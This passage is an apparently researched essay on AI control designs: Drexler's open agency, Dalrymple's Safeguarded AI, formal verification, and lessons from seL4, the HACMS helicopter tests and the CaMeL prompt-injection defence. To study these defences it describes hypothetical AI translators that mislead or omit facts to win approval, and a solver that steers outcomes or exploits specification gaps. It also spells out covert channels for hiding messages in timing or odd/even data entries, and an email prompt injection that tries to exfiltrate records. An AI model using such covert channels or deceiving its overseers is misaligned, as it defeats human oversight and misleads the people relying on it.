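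This check, like translating a problem back into plain words, fails if both models share a misreading, because the two networks then come out much alike. Even translators from different companies can share a misreading if they learned from much of the same public text, or if one company trained its model on another's output. Drexler lists similarity, including shared histories, among the conditions that help collusion.

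Shared errors are harder to prevent than collusion, because diversity among the translators is the only one of Drexler's remedies that helps. Two translators can misread a word in the same way without exchanging messages, storing earlier requests or having information about each other, so restricting these things doesn't prevent the error. Adding translators without diversity may even make matters worse, since a planner who gets the same reading from twenty systems will be more confident in it than if it came from one.

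Different training data wouldn't be enough either if all the translators learn from the same kind of reader. Suppose twenty developers use entirely separate texts, but each rewards its translator when planners approve. If planners generally dislike hearing about lost services, all twenty translators can learn to leave out that information. They could do this without any contact between them, so engineers looking for collusion would find none.

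Adversarial objectives are meant to prevent this. A developer could reward a second translator for telling the planner something important that the first one omitted. But if the reward depends on whether she changes her mind, the second translator may learn to alarm her, and she would then have two persuasive systems to resist. A safer method would be for a program to compare both explanations with the timetable and give the second translator a point for each lost service that only it reported. But this works only for facts that a program can check.

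Diverse systems are also expensive. A commenter who defended Drexler's model guessed that it would need ten to twenty times as much hardware to run, and thought that companies liable for serious failures would pay for it. Another worried that human decisions would make an open agency too slow to defend against a hostile AI. Neither the extra hardware nor the delay matters much for a bus network that will run for years, but a developer whose translator answers thousands of small requests a day will be tempted to use one model for every role.

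### Where the strong component goes

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), published before Drexler's 2023 text, Nate Soares objected to Drexler's earlier idea of dividing AI into separate services. He expected that either the separate systems would lack whatever makes general intelligence powerful, and so be too weak to matter, or one of them would contain enough of it to bring back the whole problem of alignment. Soares was answering an imagined version of Drexler and apologised in advance for any misrepresentation.

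Soares's complaint about weakness doesn't apply to the open agency, because every system in it may be as capable as its developers can make it, but his complaint about a strong component still does. Drexler's defence is that such a component would have a bounded task, a budget and rivals, and that people would choose whether to act on its plan. Soares also thought that developers who ignored the restrictions would build something uncontrollable before the restricted systems could help, a problem that no safer design solves by itself.

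*Shell games* (2022) offers a way to test designs of this kind. It compares some of them to a medieval perpetual-motion wheel whose defender always attributes the missing energy to a part that the questioner isn't examining. Similarly, a designer may call every component weak and the whole system powerful without identifying where the system works out how to have large effects. The essay allows that such a design may still be sound, since a brain is made of neurons that can do little on their own. But in that case, the weakness of the parts isn't evidence that the whole is safe.

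The same test is useful for human models. An engineer could ask each developer who decides what the planner will learn about the night buses. The proposers' developer might answer that explanation is the adviser's job. The adviser's developer might answer that the adviser only summarises what the critics report, and the critics' developer that the critics only list faults and leave the adviser to rank them. Each answer can be true, yet some combination of these systems picks the few sentences the planner will read. If the engineer can't tell where that happens, she doesn't know which component to test for manipulation.

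Dalrymple accepts that his own related architecture contains a strong component, the one that does the engineering. It would have something close to general intelligence, and formal specifications would direct it. A program would use model checking to verify that the component's designs meet those specifications in every situation the world model allows. He also accepts that this approach avoids the central problem of alignment, if that problem is to build a system to which humanity could happily defer forever. His aim is more limited, and he expects that people will eventually need something more ambitious.

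This is a good answer to the charge that the design hides its most dangerous part. In the bus example, the solver's goals don't matter, provided that the network passes the check and the solver can affect the world in no other way. But mistakes in the specification matter more when the solver is strong. Suppose the specification requires a stop within 500 metres of every address and at most sixty vehicles. A network whose buses visit each stop once a day satisfies both conditions. The planner can add a limit on waits, but a strong solver may meet it with routes so indirect that nobody would use them. A weak solver might never have found such a network, so better solvers need more careful specifications.

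Whoever writes the specification therefore takes on much of the work of deciding what the system should do. People can write one for sixty buses, but a critic of Dalrymple's plan objected that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. If a translator writes it, Soares's objection applies to the translator. To formalise "make the city centre pleasant again", the translator has to understand what residents want about as well as a single powerful system would, and no specification directs it, because its job is to produce the specification. Dalrymple makes the task smaller by requiring specifications only to limit the worst harms and secure a basic minimum, not to capture everything people value.

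The rival and critic roles in Drexler's model could help here too. One translator would write the specification, and another would earn a reward for finding a network that satisfies it but that the planner rejects. The second translator can't invent a fault, because a program confirms that its network meets the specification and calculates the journey times she sees. But it needs a model of her to guess what she will reject, and it has no reason to look for harms she would accept because she doesn't recognise them. For instance, she may approve a timetable that leaves drivers too little time to rest, and the second translator would then earn nothing for finding it.

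## From the Open Agency Architecture to Safeguarded AI

Careful specifications matter more as solvers get stronger, and since 2022 Dalrymple has worked on a design that depends on them. He called the first version the Open Agency Architecture, after Drexler's model. With help from AI, people would write a mathematical model of the relevant parts of the world, and stakeholders would agree on limits that no plan may break. A powerful solver, sealed off from everything else, would search for a plan within those limits. People would carry out the plan for a limited time and then decide whether to continue.

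In the 2022 version, the solver could have learned about people only from the world model, its only source of information, so it was close to the human-blind solver of the divided design. That changed when the design became Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple set up at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British funding body. In his original thesis for the programme (2024), the solver is an adapted frontier model. Frontier models are the most capable general AI models, and they learn from enormous amounts of human text. Safety now comes from a gatekeeper rather than from the solver's ignorance of people. The gatekeeper releases the solver's work only with evidence that it meets the specification.

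### What the guarantee is relative to

Dalrymple and colleagues call the general approach guaranteed safe AI. Their definition requires a specification that expresses how much risk a society accepts, ideally decided through collective deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification, and should overestimate the dangers where that is feasible. The verifier has to show that the system meets the specification, or put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The definition also allows an estimate of that probability that is only certain to approach the right value as the computer runs for longer. A planner who is told that her bus network is guaranteed should therefore ask which of these guarantees it has.

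For the bus network, a guarantee might read: given these roads, this table of trips and these bus speeds, nobody waits more than 30 minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for the possibility that the world model is wrong. If the chance of its being wrong is at most ε in each step, then a plan that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with a probability of at least

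(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the bus model has a one in a thousand chance of failing each day, a 30-day guarantee has about a 97% chance of holding, and a one-year guarantee about 69%. This is a reason to carry out plans for short periods and then verify them again. Dalrymple and colleagues also want to monitor a system while it runs and switch to a backup if observations contradict the model. But ε is itself a judgement about the world and can't be derived from a proof.

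### Cleverness that only saves time

Dalrymple prefers algorithms that rely on clever heuristics, or rules of thumb for guiding a search, to be fast but not to be correct. Branch and bound is one example. Suppose a program has to prove that a trip from the northern district to the hospital never takes more than 60 minutes. Traffic, t, ranges from 0 on empty roads to 1 in the worst rush hour. The ride takes 30 + 20t minutes, and the wait is at most 20 − 15t minutes because more buses run when the roads are busy.

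The program adds the worst ride to the worst wait. For the full range of traffic, that gives 50 + 20 = 70 minutes, which is over the limit, although the worst ride and the worst wait never occur together. The program therefore divides the range and tries again:

| Traffic | Worst ride | Worst wait | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 45 minutes | 12.5 minutes | 57.5 minutes |
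| 0.75 to 1 | 50 minutes | 8.75 minutes | 58.75 minutes |

None of the bounds exceeds 60 minutes, so the claim is proven. A heuristic decides where to divide the range. A good heuristic finds these three pieces quickly and a poor one may need hundreds, but no heuristic can make the program accept a false claim. For example, no division of the range could prove a limit of 54 minutes, because the longest trip takes 55.

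An AI that supplies the heuristic could know everything about the planner and still have no way to mislead her about the result. Dalrymple thinks that speeding up such calculations would also give AI systems a very poor means of seeking power or coordinating with each other. Unlike human-blindness, this protection doesn't weaken as the AI learns more about people.

The heuristic has more influence when the program searches for a network than when it checks a claim about one. If a million networks meet the specification and the program returns the first it finds, the heuristic's choice can carry about 20 bits of information. A solver with its own goals could use that freedom to favour one bus company. The planner could remove most of this freedom by requiring the highest-scoring network and a proof that no other scores higher, but with 10^82 candidates such a proof may be infeasible.

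### Assistants that write the model

Models of people enter this design first through the AI systems that help people write the formal documents. The original thesis proposed fine-tuning AI models to translate between human and formal language, the same job as the translator's. These assistants would also extract mathematical models from scientific papers and discuss parts of the world model with engineers. Because everything else depends on the result, Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit it.

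*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) gives a sense of what the auditors would face. It tested 410 first attempts by language models to write formal models of games and open-ended situations. Of the 135 game models, 134 passed the mechanical checks, but only 28 exactly matched the reference. The language models tended to add extra structure to the games, and most of them left out necessary structure in the open-ended situations. The benchmark is small and hand-made, so these figures are not general error rates.

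The paper points out that a missing stakeholder changes the safety calculation, and that even a correct planning program can't compensate for it. If an assistant leaves night-shift workers out of the bus model, the verifier can correctly prove that nobody in the model has a long wait after midnight, even if the workers do.

### A formal account of harm

The specification needs an account of what counts as harm. The original thesis gives the example of a limit on counterfactual harm, which in words is

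P(someone is harmed who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing) ≤ δ,

where δ is the risk that people have agreed to accept. The comparison keeps the AI from being blamed for accidents that would have happened anyway, but somebody has to decide what doing nothing means. If the old night bus would have kept running, withdrawing it may harm a nurse who can no longer get home. If the old contract was about to expire and leave the city without buses, the same network does her no harm by this definition. The network could fail the first test and pass the second.

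Some limits require very little information about people. Dalrymple's example is that someone who knows nothing about music can protect listeners' hearing by keeping the volume below 80 decibels. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm in general is harder to define, because people disagree about borderline cases. Measurable substitutes for harm also tend to fail once a strong system optimises them (Goodhart's law). For instance, if a specification tried to limit isolation by requiring a minimum number of bus rides per resident, a solver could meet it by making everybody change buses twice.

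Dalrymple and colleagues also describe specifications written in logic that use neural networks to recognise human concepts. A network that recognises distress, for example, is a model of people inside the specification. Even a solver that had no model of people could exploit the network's mistakes by changing the bus routes until the network detected no distress.

Guaranteeing that the translator's explanations do no harm would be harder still. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a robust specification for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. For the bus network, that model would have to include what the planner believes before and after she reads the explanation. One critic of Dalrymple's plan didn't know how anyone would even start to prove that a statement won't persuade people in ways they would not have approved of beforehand. The programme's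 methods can therefore provide guarantees about the timetable much more easily than about its explanation.

### Passengers and patients

The world model has to include people whenever their behaviour affects the outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, and they note that such a model would amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest using nondeterminism instead. The world model lists a set of things people might do, without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for all of them.

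Suppose 500 residents of a district travel in the rush hour, and between 20% and 60% of them will take the bus. If each bus carries 50 people, guaranteeing that everybody can board requires six buses, although two might be enough. The range gives the solver almost nothing it could use to manipulate anyone, since it doesn't include people's reasons for taking the bus. But extra buses cost money, and if the range is too wide, no affordable network will meet the guarantee.

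The original thesis lists transport and infectious disease among the possible applications, and a range may be too crude for an epidemic. In a simple invented model, each infected person infects 2.5 others, and restrictions prevent 70% of the infections that people who follow them would otherwise cause. If a share c of the population follows the restrictions, each infected person infects

2.5 × (1 − 0.7c)

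others. At 90% compliance the result is 0.925, so the epidemic shrinks. At 80% it is 1.1, so the epidemic grows. If the world model allows anything between 80% and 90%, the verifier can't prove that these restrictions will work.

A modeller might therefore add the effect of public announcements on compliance. The solver could then choose the announcements too. If exaggerating the number of deaths raises compliance from 80% to 90% in the model, a plan that includes the exaggeration will pass the check unless the specification forbids it. The solver doesn't need to have learned any psychology in training, because the world model supplies it.

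*AI and World Models* (2026) argues that world models should include much more about people. According to the paper, a safe AI system needs models of the social and mental worlds and an explicit model of the common ground with its user, meaning what both take for granted. It proposes writing these models as conventional symbolic programs, so that people can prove things about them. An overseer could inspect such a program more easily than the weights of a neural network. But a record of what the planner takes for granted also shows what she is unlikely to check, and a solver with access to the whole world model could use that information.

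Dalrymple's original thesis warns that even a fully transparent model of crime or social outcomes may contain bias in its structure or its numbers that is hard for auditors to notice.

### Two cities from one request

A planner can get two very different bus networks from the same request, each with a valid proof. In a hypothetical city with 30 bus corridors, ten run through dense districts with 8,000 residents each, and twenty run through outlying districts with 1,000 residents each. A round trip takes an hour, so two buses on a corridor provide service every 30 minutes. The planner asks for a network without long waits and can pay for 60 buses.

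One translator might reasonably interpret her request as requiring a bus at least every 30 minutes on every corridor, while another might just as reasonably interpret it as requiring a bus at least every 10 minutes for at least 80% of residents.

| Specification | Dense districts (80,000 residents) | Outlying districts (20,000 residents) | Buses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every corridor, at least every 30 minutes | Every 30 minutes | Every 30 minutes | 30 × 2 = 60 |
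| 80% of residents, at least every 10 minutes | Every 10 minutes | No buses | 10 × 6 = 60 |

Each specification uses the whole fleet and allows only one way to distribute it, so a solver can prove its answer correct and has no freedom to do anything else. After ten years, households without cars may have left the outlying districts of the second city, and builders may have put up flats along its frequent routes. A world model with a fixed table of trips would have predicted neither. The translator made the important decision, what the planner meant by long waits, before the solver started.

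### Asking the planner instead of predicting her

Programmers face the same problem when AI writes code for them. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. The user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, or [1, 3, 4], which drops every repeated number. A programmer can specify either result exactly, but only the user can say which is right. Lahiri considers this the central bottleneck in turning people's intentions into specifications.

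Experts can miss flaws in a specification. Lahiri describes one that GPT-4 wrote for a program to find the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it as strong, but an empty result always satisfies it, even when the lists share elements.

An automated test revealed the gap. It alters examples of correct results to make them wrong, then measures how many of the wrong results the specification rejects. An engineer could test a bus specification by removing a necessary night service from each of 100 good networks and counting how many still pass. She wouldn't need to model the planner or read the formula closely, but the test would cover only the kinds of damage she had thought to try.

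TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, generates several candidate programs, finds an input for which they give different results, and asks the user whether a particular result is right. It discards the candidates that are inconsistent with the answer. In a small study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%.

A translator could do the same for the two bus networks. It could show the planner both timetables and ask whether outlying districts should have a bus every 30 minutes if that means dense districts also have one every 30 minutes, instead of every 10. To come up with that question, the translator only has to find where the two specifications differ. It doesn't have to predict her answer, so it needs a much simpler human model than a translator that guesses what she wants.

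Each yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so choosing among 1,000 specifications takes at least ten questions in the worst case. The method can't find an interpretation that none of the candidates contains. A translator that words the questions can also influence the answers, for example by asking whether the planner wants to abandon 20,000 residents. Using a fixed program to present the figures in the same format every time would give the translator less room to do this.

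### The pivot

In November 2025, ARIA abandoned its plan to fund one organisation to develop the specialised AI for its Safeguarded AI programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the programme needed would probably soon arrive without its help. He had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million for this work to its open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof.

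In the programme's new thesis of May 2026, its current director, Ammann, gives another reason for the change of direction. The original plan was partly meant to build an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. She considers such a consensus less likely to come in time, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient.

The pivot leaves the strong component to the companies that build frontier models, and those models contain a great deal of knowledge about people. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues had also described the possibility of a more restricted AI that would work only with a theorem prover and learn only from mathematics and computer science. It would have had little knowledge of the outside world and been much closer to a human-blind solver. Safeguarded AI isn't set up to train such a system because its machine-learning track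 was cancelled.

The programme's first applications are in cybersecurity, where earlier projects had shown that verified software can withstand sustained attacks. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for connections between parts of critical infrastructure. Its specification can describe which data may pass and needs hardly any model of people, though a firewall can't stop an employee from giving a caller her password. Transport and epidemiology are still on Ammann's list of possible applications, and they would raise the harder questions about people again.

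The programme funds tools for elicitation and auditing because, as Ammann puts it, the "trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Elicitation tools are meant to help people express their goals, including knowledge that is hard to put into words or is spread across several people. Auditing tools are meant to show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

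Both kinds of tool do part of the translator's job and can carry its risks. A system that helps a planner express something she can't easily put into words has to infer what she means. An auditing tool that selects ten of 5,000 assumptions for her to read can omit a bad one. A partial remedy is again to have a program search for harmful networks that still pass the specification.

Ammann lists as an open question how much AI can help with this work, because that depends on how aligned and reliable the AI systems are. If an AI writes false proofs, the checker rejects them and the programme loses time, but if it helps to write a specification dishonestly, the checker may accept everything that follows. The open question therefore matters most where the AI works with people's intentions.

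Ammann also wants specifications to be legitimate in the eyes of the people they affect. The planner can choose between the two bus networks, but the residents of the outlying districts will have to live with her choice. The programme's interests include quantitative bargaining methods for such conflicts. A standard one, the Nash bargaining solution, maximises the product of the two groups' gains over having no agreement. Suppose no agreement means no buses, and each group's gain is the number of buses per hour on its corridors. If x is that number in the dense districts and y the number in the outlying ones, the method maximises

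x × y, subject to 10x + 20y = 60.

The solution is x = 3 and y = 1.5, which means a bus every 20 minutes in the dense districts and every 40 minutes in the outlying ones. Weighting the two groups by population changes the intervals to 12.5 and 100 minutes. Bargaining theory can make the compromise explicit, but people still have to choose the weights and decide how to measure what a bus is worth to each group.

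### Objections to real-world guarantees

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the physical world is too messy for strong guarantees. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to get. He adds that engineers have understood these practical limits for decades.

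Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. They also point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. Dalrymple once shared the doubt that proofs about a model could establish much about reality, but came to think that good enough models are plausible.

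They also argue that an AI that is dangerous because it can reliably carry out complicated plans would need an accurate world model, so a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This reply is weaker, because people may be unable to read the AI's model, and the guarantee needs one they can audit. The AI's model also has to be right about far fewer things than the guarantee's. To deceive one planner, the AI only has to predict her reaction to one explanation, while a guarantee against deception has to cover every explanation the AI might give and every planner who might read it.

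Biology is a difficult case. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that some of the proposed guarantees would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that even a perfect theory of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, since that also depends on facts about human cells. They suggest starting with easier guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Such a specification can refer to DNA sequences without modelling the human body, but it doesn't protect against pathogens missing from its list.

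Max Tegmark, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, is more optimistic about software. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated method turned what it had learned into ordinary code, and his team proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training data. He calls this a toy example. Addition also has an agreed definition, whereas a translator would need an agreed specification of an honest explanation before anyone could prove that it gives one.

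Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't accept it as a substitute for work on the safety of general AI. He thinks systems restricted to verified tools would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple tried to address this problem in the original thesis with a calculation about incentives. It suggested that countries or companies could rationally agree to use superhuman AI only with quantitative guarantees if the transition took less than 15 years and the restricted systems delivered more than 5% of the value of unrestricted ones. The 2026 thesis no longer relies on such an agreement. Verified firewalls and control systems would be useful even if the strongest AI models remained unrestricted, but the general models that write specifications and explain results would still have no guarantee of their own.

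## What computer security teaches about isolating a dangerous component

Computer engineers often have to run software they don't trust. They decide which parts of a system must work correctly, keep those parts small enough to examine thoroughly, and confine everything else so that it can do little damage. The divided design treats the solver much the same way, so the engineers' experience is evidence about how well the design might work.

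### The trusted computing base

*Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) describes the trusted computing base as the small amount of software and hardware that security depends on, as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. Suppose a system has to decide whether somebody may open a file. It may need to search databases and contact distant servers for evidence of permission, but a very simple program can then check whether the evidence is sufficient. Only the checking program and the encryption it relies on need to be trustworthy. The paper calls such a system "fail-secure" because a failed search may turn away somebody who has permission but won't admit anybody who doesn't.

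A solver that must provide a certificate is in the same position as that search. A bad solver can leave the planner without a bus network, but it can't get an invalid one past a sound proof checker.

Engineers keep the trusted computing base small because large programs contain too many mistakes. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. By that rule, an operating system with 20 million lines has at least 20,000 bugs, while a component with 10,000 lines has between 10 and 30. Larger programs are also harder to prove correct. According to Heiser, the effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so doubling the length quadruples the work.

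Keeping the base small is hard because useful systems need exceptions to their own rules. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, gives the example of a military computer whose kernel, the core of its operating system, prevents information from flowing from secret files to less secret ones. The program that manages the printer has to read documents at every level, so it runs at the highest one. The kernel therefore stops it from deleting a less secret document after printing it, because even a deletion could pass information to a lower level. Designers solved such problems by exempting certain programs, called "trusted processes", from the rule, which made those programs part of the trusted computing base.

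The translator is a trusted process in this sense. Under the divided design, information about people should not reach the solver, but the translator's job is to find out what a person wants and pass it on in another form. Rushby complained that nobody had stated what a trusted process must do to deserve its exemption, so "we do not know what it is that we have to prove". He mentions a system that passed messages between a secret network and a less secret one, with an officer reading everything sent to the less secret one. Verifying the system's trusted processes took far more resources than its builders had planned.

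Rushby proposed treating each component as if it had its own computer, connected to the others by only a few wires. A separation kernel creates this arrangement on a single machine, giving each component an environment it can't distinguish from a separate computer. To verify the kernel, engineers "cut" the permitted wires by replacing each piece of shared memory with two separate pieces. If they can prove that the components are then completely isolated, the permitted wires were the only connections. The kernel is much simpler because it doesn't need to enforce any rule about secrets. One that Rushby describes used only about 5,000 words of memory.

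### seL4

The best-known verified kernel is seL4, a microkernel, meaning it contains only the functions that need full control of the hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, says the original version had 8,700 lines of C and a proof of 200,000 lines. Heiser reports that the proofs have since grown to well over a million lines.

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* that designing and writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving that the code matched its specification took another 20.5. About nine of those 20.5 went into general tools and eleven into seL4 itself. The total cost was $362 per line of code, which they consider low for this level of assurance. Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had already revealed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed 144 more.

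The seL4 project says that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. It has found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what people still have to take on trust:

- about 340 lines of assembly code, which control the hardware directly;
- about 1,200 lines that start the kernel;
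- the hardware itself, which must work as the formal model predicts;
- devices that can write to memory without going through the processor, which must be absent or well behaved.

The proof also doesn't show that the specification is the right one. Trustworthy Systems compares a specification to a contract in which you may have written something you didn't mean. Heiser explains that no proof can settle this, because people's expectations are informal. The seL4 team narrowed the gap between the specification and those expectations by proving that the specification has desirable properties, such as preventing one program from altering another's data without permission.

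A city could do the same with its bus specification. An engineer who has never seen the translator's work could write a few requirements, such as a night bus for every district, and a program could try to prove that every network the specification allows meets them. If the translator had left out the night buses, the proof would fail before the solver designed anything, but the planner would still depend on the engineer to think of them.

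### An attack on a helicopter

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested this approach on vehicles. DARPA, the American military's research agency, hired professional attackers to try to break into them. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in 2013 the attackers compromised Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and could have crashed it or sent it wherever they liked.

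Engineers then rebuilt the software of the helicopter and a smaller quadcopter, using seL4 to divide each aircraft's mission computer into partitions. One partition ran verified code for communicating with the ground, and another ran an ordinary Linux system with unverified camera software.

The attackers had six weeks with the new versions. They also had the source code and full knowledge of the design. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, report that the attackers could not break in remotely. Even with root access to the Linux partition, which gave them complete control of it, they could not get out of it or disrupt either aircraft. In one test, they attacked from inside while the quadcopter was flying. The quadcopter lost its camera software but kept flying normally.

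In February 2017 the helicopter itself flew under cyberattack, with a safety pilot on board. Malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick compromised some of its systems but did not affect its safe operation, and the pilot never touched the controls.

Both accounts come from people involved in the work, and six weeks without a successful attack doesn't show that none is possible. The programme also excluded physical tampering and assumed that the hardware was correct. Still, the attackers had beaten the earlier software under similar conditions. The engineers made the later version withstand attack without verifying most of its code, because they could concentrate on the parts that confined the rest.

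### Comparing the aircraft with the divided design

Root access gave the attackers roughly the position a hostile solver would have, with complete control of one partition and no authority outside it. The other parts of the comparison vary in how well they fit.

| On the aircraft | In the divided design | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Camera software under the attackers' control | Solver | Well, if the solver can only return designs |
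| seL4, which confines the camera software | Whatever confines the solver | Well; seL4 might even do both jobs |
| Component that passes on only authenticated commands | Proof checker that accepts only valid certificates | Well; both apply exact rules |
| Commands in a fixed format | Formal problems from the translator | Poorly; the planner's request starts in ordinary language |
| Operator on the ground | Planner | Partly; both act on what the system shows them |

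Confining the solver follows the principle of least privilege, under which each component gets only the access it needs. The bus solver needs a map, a table of trips and a score, but not an internet connection or the planner's name. A narrow interface also helps, as it did on the quadcopter, which provably ignored any message that wasn't both authenticated and correctly formed.

However, a very capable solver might be a better attacker than DARPA's team, and it would have good reason to attack whatever the proofs assume. Heiser gives the example of Rowhammer, an attack that causes errors in memory chips by repeatedly accessing the same locations, which no proof about seL4's code can rule out. Developers could reduce the danger by giving the solver a separate computer, which is the physical separation that Rushby's kernel imitates.

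What a system is supposed to guarantee determines which components belong to its trusted computing base. To be sure that a bus network solves the formal problem, the planner has to trust the proof checker and the computer it runs on. To be sure that she understands what she is approving, she also has to trust the translator. The first base might contain a few thousand lines of code, while the second includes an entire language model. Ammann remarked that trust concentrates in the specifications, and if a language model writes them, the planner has to trust that model.

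Engineers have removed a large, unreliable translator from a trusted computing base before. A compiler translates C code into instructions that a processor can run, and the one that Heiser's team uses has hundreds of thousands of lines and probably contains bugs. The team uses a separate set of tools to prove that the compiler's output for the finished kernel behaves as the C code should, instead of verifying the compiler itself. If the compiler's output is wrong, the proof fails and nobody has to run it.

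A similar check on each translation could in principle remove the bus translator from the trusted computing base. But the tools for seL4 compare two formal texts, while the planner's request is in ordinary language. A round-trip check is the nearest substitute, and it gives evidence instead of proof. The explanation is somewhat easier to check, because a program can compare its statements about departure times with the timetable. The translator therefore leaves the trusted computing base only for claims that can be checked independently.

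Comparing the work of independent translators could also make this part of the system fail-secure. If their specifications allowed different networks, the system could stop until the planner chose between them. A disagreement would then delay her instead of giving her the wrong network.

### Covert channels

Components can exchange information through paths that nobody intended for communication. Security engineers call these paths covert channels, and they correspond to leakage in the divided design. For example, a translator allowed to send only formal problems could still send a message by varying when it sends them. If the solver can measure a delay of up to one second to the nearest millisecond, each problem can carry log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 extra bits. Forty problems could then carry 400 bits, or about eight words of English.

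A table of trips between 100 junctions has 9,900 entries, which leaves much more room for hidden data. By making each entry odd or even, the translator could hide 9,900 bits, or about 200 words. No entry would change by more than one trip, so the bus network would hardly change. The limit on what a solver can learn from its problems already includes these bits, because they are part of the table.

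Rushby describes a similar problem in an encryption device. Part of the device handles readable messages and sends them through an encryption unit to the network. It also needs an unencrypted connection for technical details such as addresses, and it could misuse this connection to send the messages themselves. Its software is too large to verify, so a small program called a "censor" checks that whatever passes along the connection looks like legitimate technical traffic. Rushby says a fairly simple censor can reduce leaks to an acceptable level, but doesn't claim that it stops them all.

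A censor for the bus solver could release problems at fixed times. If the table of trips also came straight from the census, the translator could hide a message only in the weights and limits. A hidden message also works only if the solver can read it. Two components trained together might develop a code, but a separately trained solver would probably treat the odd and even entries as noise.

Preventing leaks seems to be harder than preventing interference. Klein and colleagues needed 7.4 person-months to prove that programs running on seL4 can't gain unauthorised access or alter one another's data, but 40.7 to prove that they can't learn one another's secrets. For the second proof, they had to change how the kernel chooses which program to run next, because those choices could leak information. That proof still doesn't cover leaks through timing, though Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification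 project* describes work on the problem. The HACMS attackers were mostly trying to interfere with the helicopter. Human-blindness requires a guarantee against leaks, so the helicopter's success is weaker evidence for it than for confinement.

### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues applied similar ideas to language models in CaMeL (2025). CaMeL protects an assistant against prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a document and the model follows them. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. Another reads untrusted documents but can't send messages or use other tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks the rules before using a tool.

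Suppose the planner asks such an assistant to find the number of night passengers in a bus company's email and add it to her report. The email also contains a hidden instruction to send the passenger records to a stranger. The instruction may fool the model that reads the email, but that model can't send anything, and the program was complete before anybody opened the email. This protection makes the assistant less flexible, since it can't fully plan a request such as "follow the instructions in this email" in advance.

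CaMeL separates planning from reading, while the divided design separates modelling people from solving problems. Both rely on ordinary software to limit what a language model can do. But CaMeL mainly defends against hostile text from outside, and it relies on the planning model to interpret the user's request correctly. Like the translator, that model turns a request into something formal. If it misunderstands the user, the software will carry out the wrong program.

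The model that reads the email can also return a false number. If the company has understated its night passengers, or the hidden instruction makes the model report three instead of 300, the false number can still end up in the report. The software can label the number as coming from the email, so the planner would at least know where to look, but it can't check whether the number is right.

### When the permitted message is the danger

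The quadcopter has the same weakness. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a design in which the quadcopter's Linux partition is allowed to send image data to the ground station through the trusted component that handles encryption. Compromised camera software could send a false picture, and the trusted component would encrypt it correctly. An operator who saw an obstacle in the picture might order the quadcopter to turn. The quadcopter would carry out her command because it was properly authenticated, and the attackers would have influenced its flight without breaking out of their partition.

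The proofs cover paths through the computer, but not paths that run through a person. Security engineers can often leave such cases to others because the system can work without the isolated component, as an aircraft can fly without its camera. A planner, however, needs the translator's explanation, and the main danger in the divided design is that the explanation misleads her even when it is delivered correctly. Narrowing the interface between the translator and the solver doesn't reduce that danger.

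She is also part of the trusted computing base, like the officer who read outgoing messages in Rushby's example. The system is only as secure as her judgement, and nobody can prove that she will notice a missing district when she is tired. The translator may also have learned which districts she tends to miss. Its ordinary messages change what the planner believes, whereas an attacker can't change seL4's code by sending it a well-chosen message.

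The lessons Fisher and colleagues draw from verified software are discouraging for anyone hoping to verify the translator instead. They advise engineers to develop a program and its proof together, rather than verify an existing program, so that they can choose code that is easy to reason about. A language model has billions of numbers produced by training, and nobody chose them to be easy to reason about. Fisher and colleagues also think seL4 took more effort than a verified compiler partly because correct behaviour is harder to specify for a kernel. Specifying what makes an explanation correct would be harder still.

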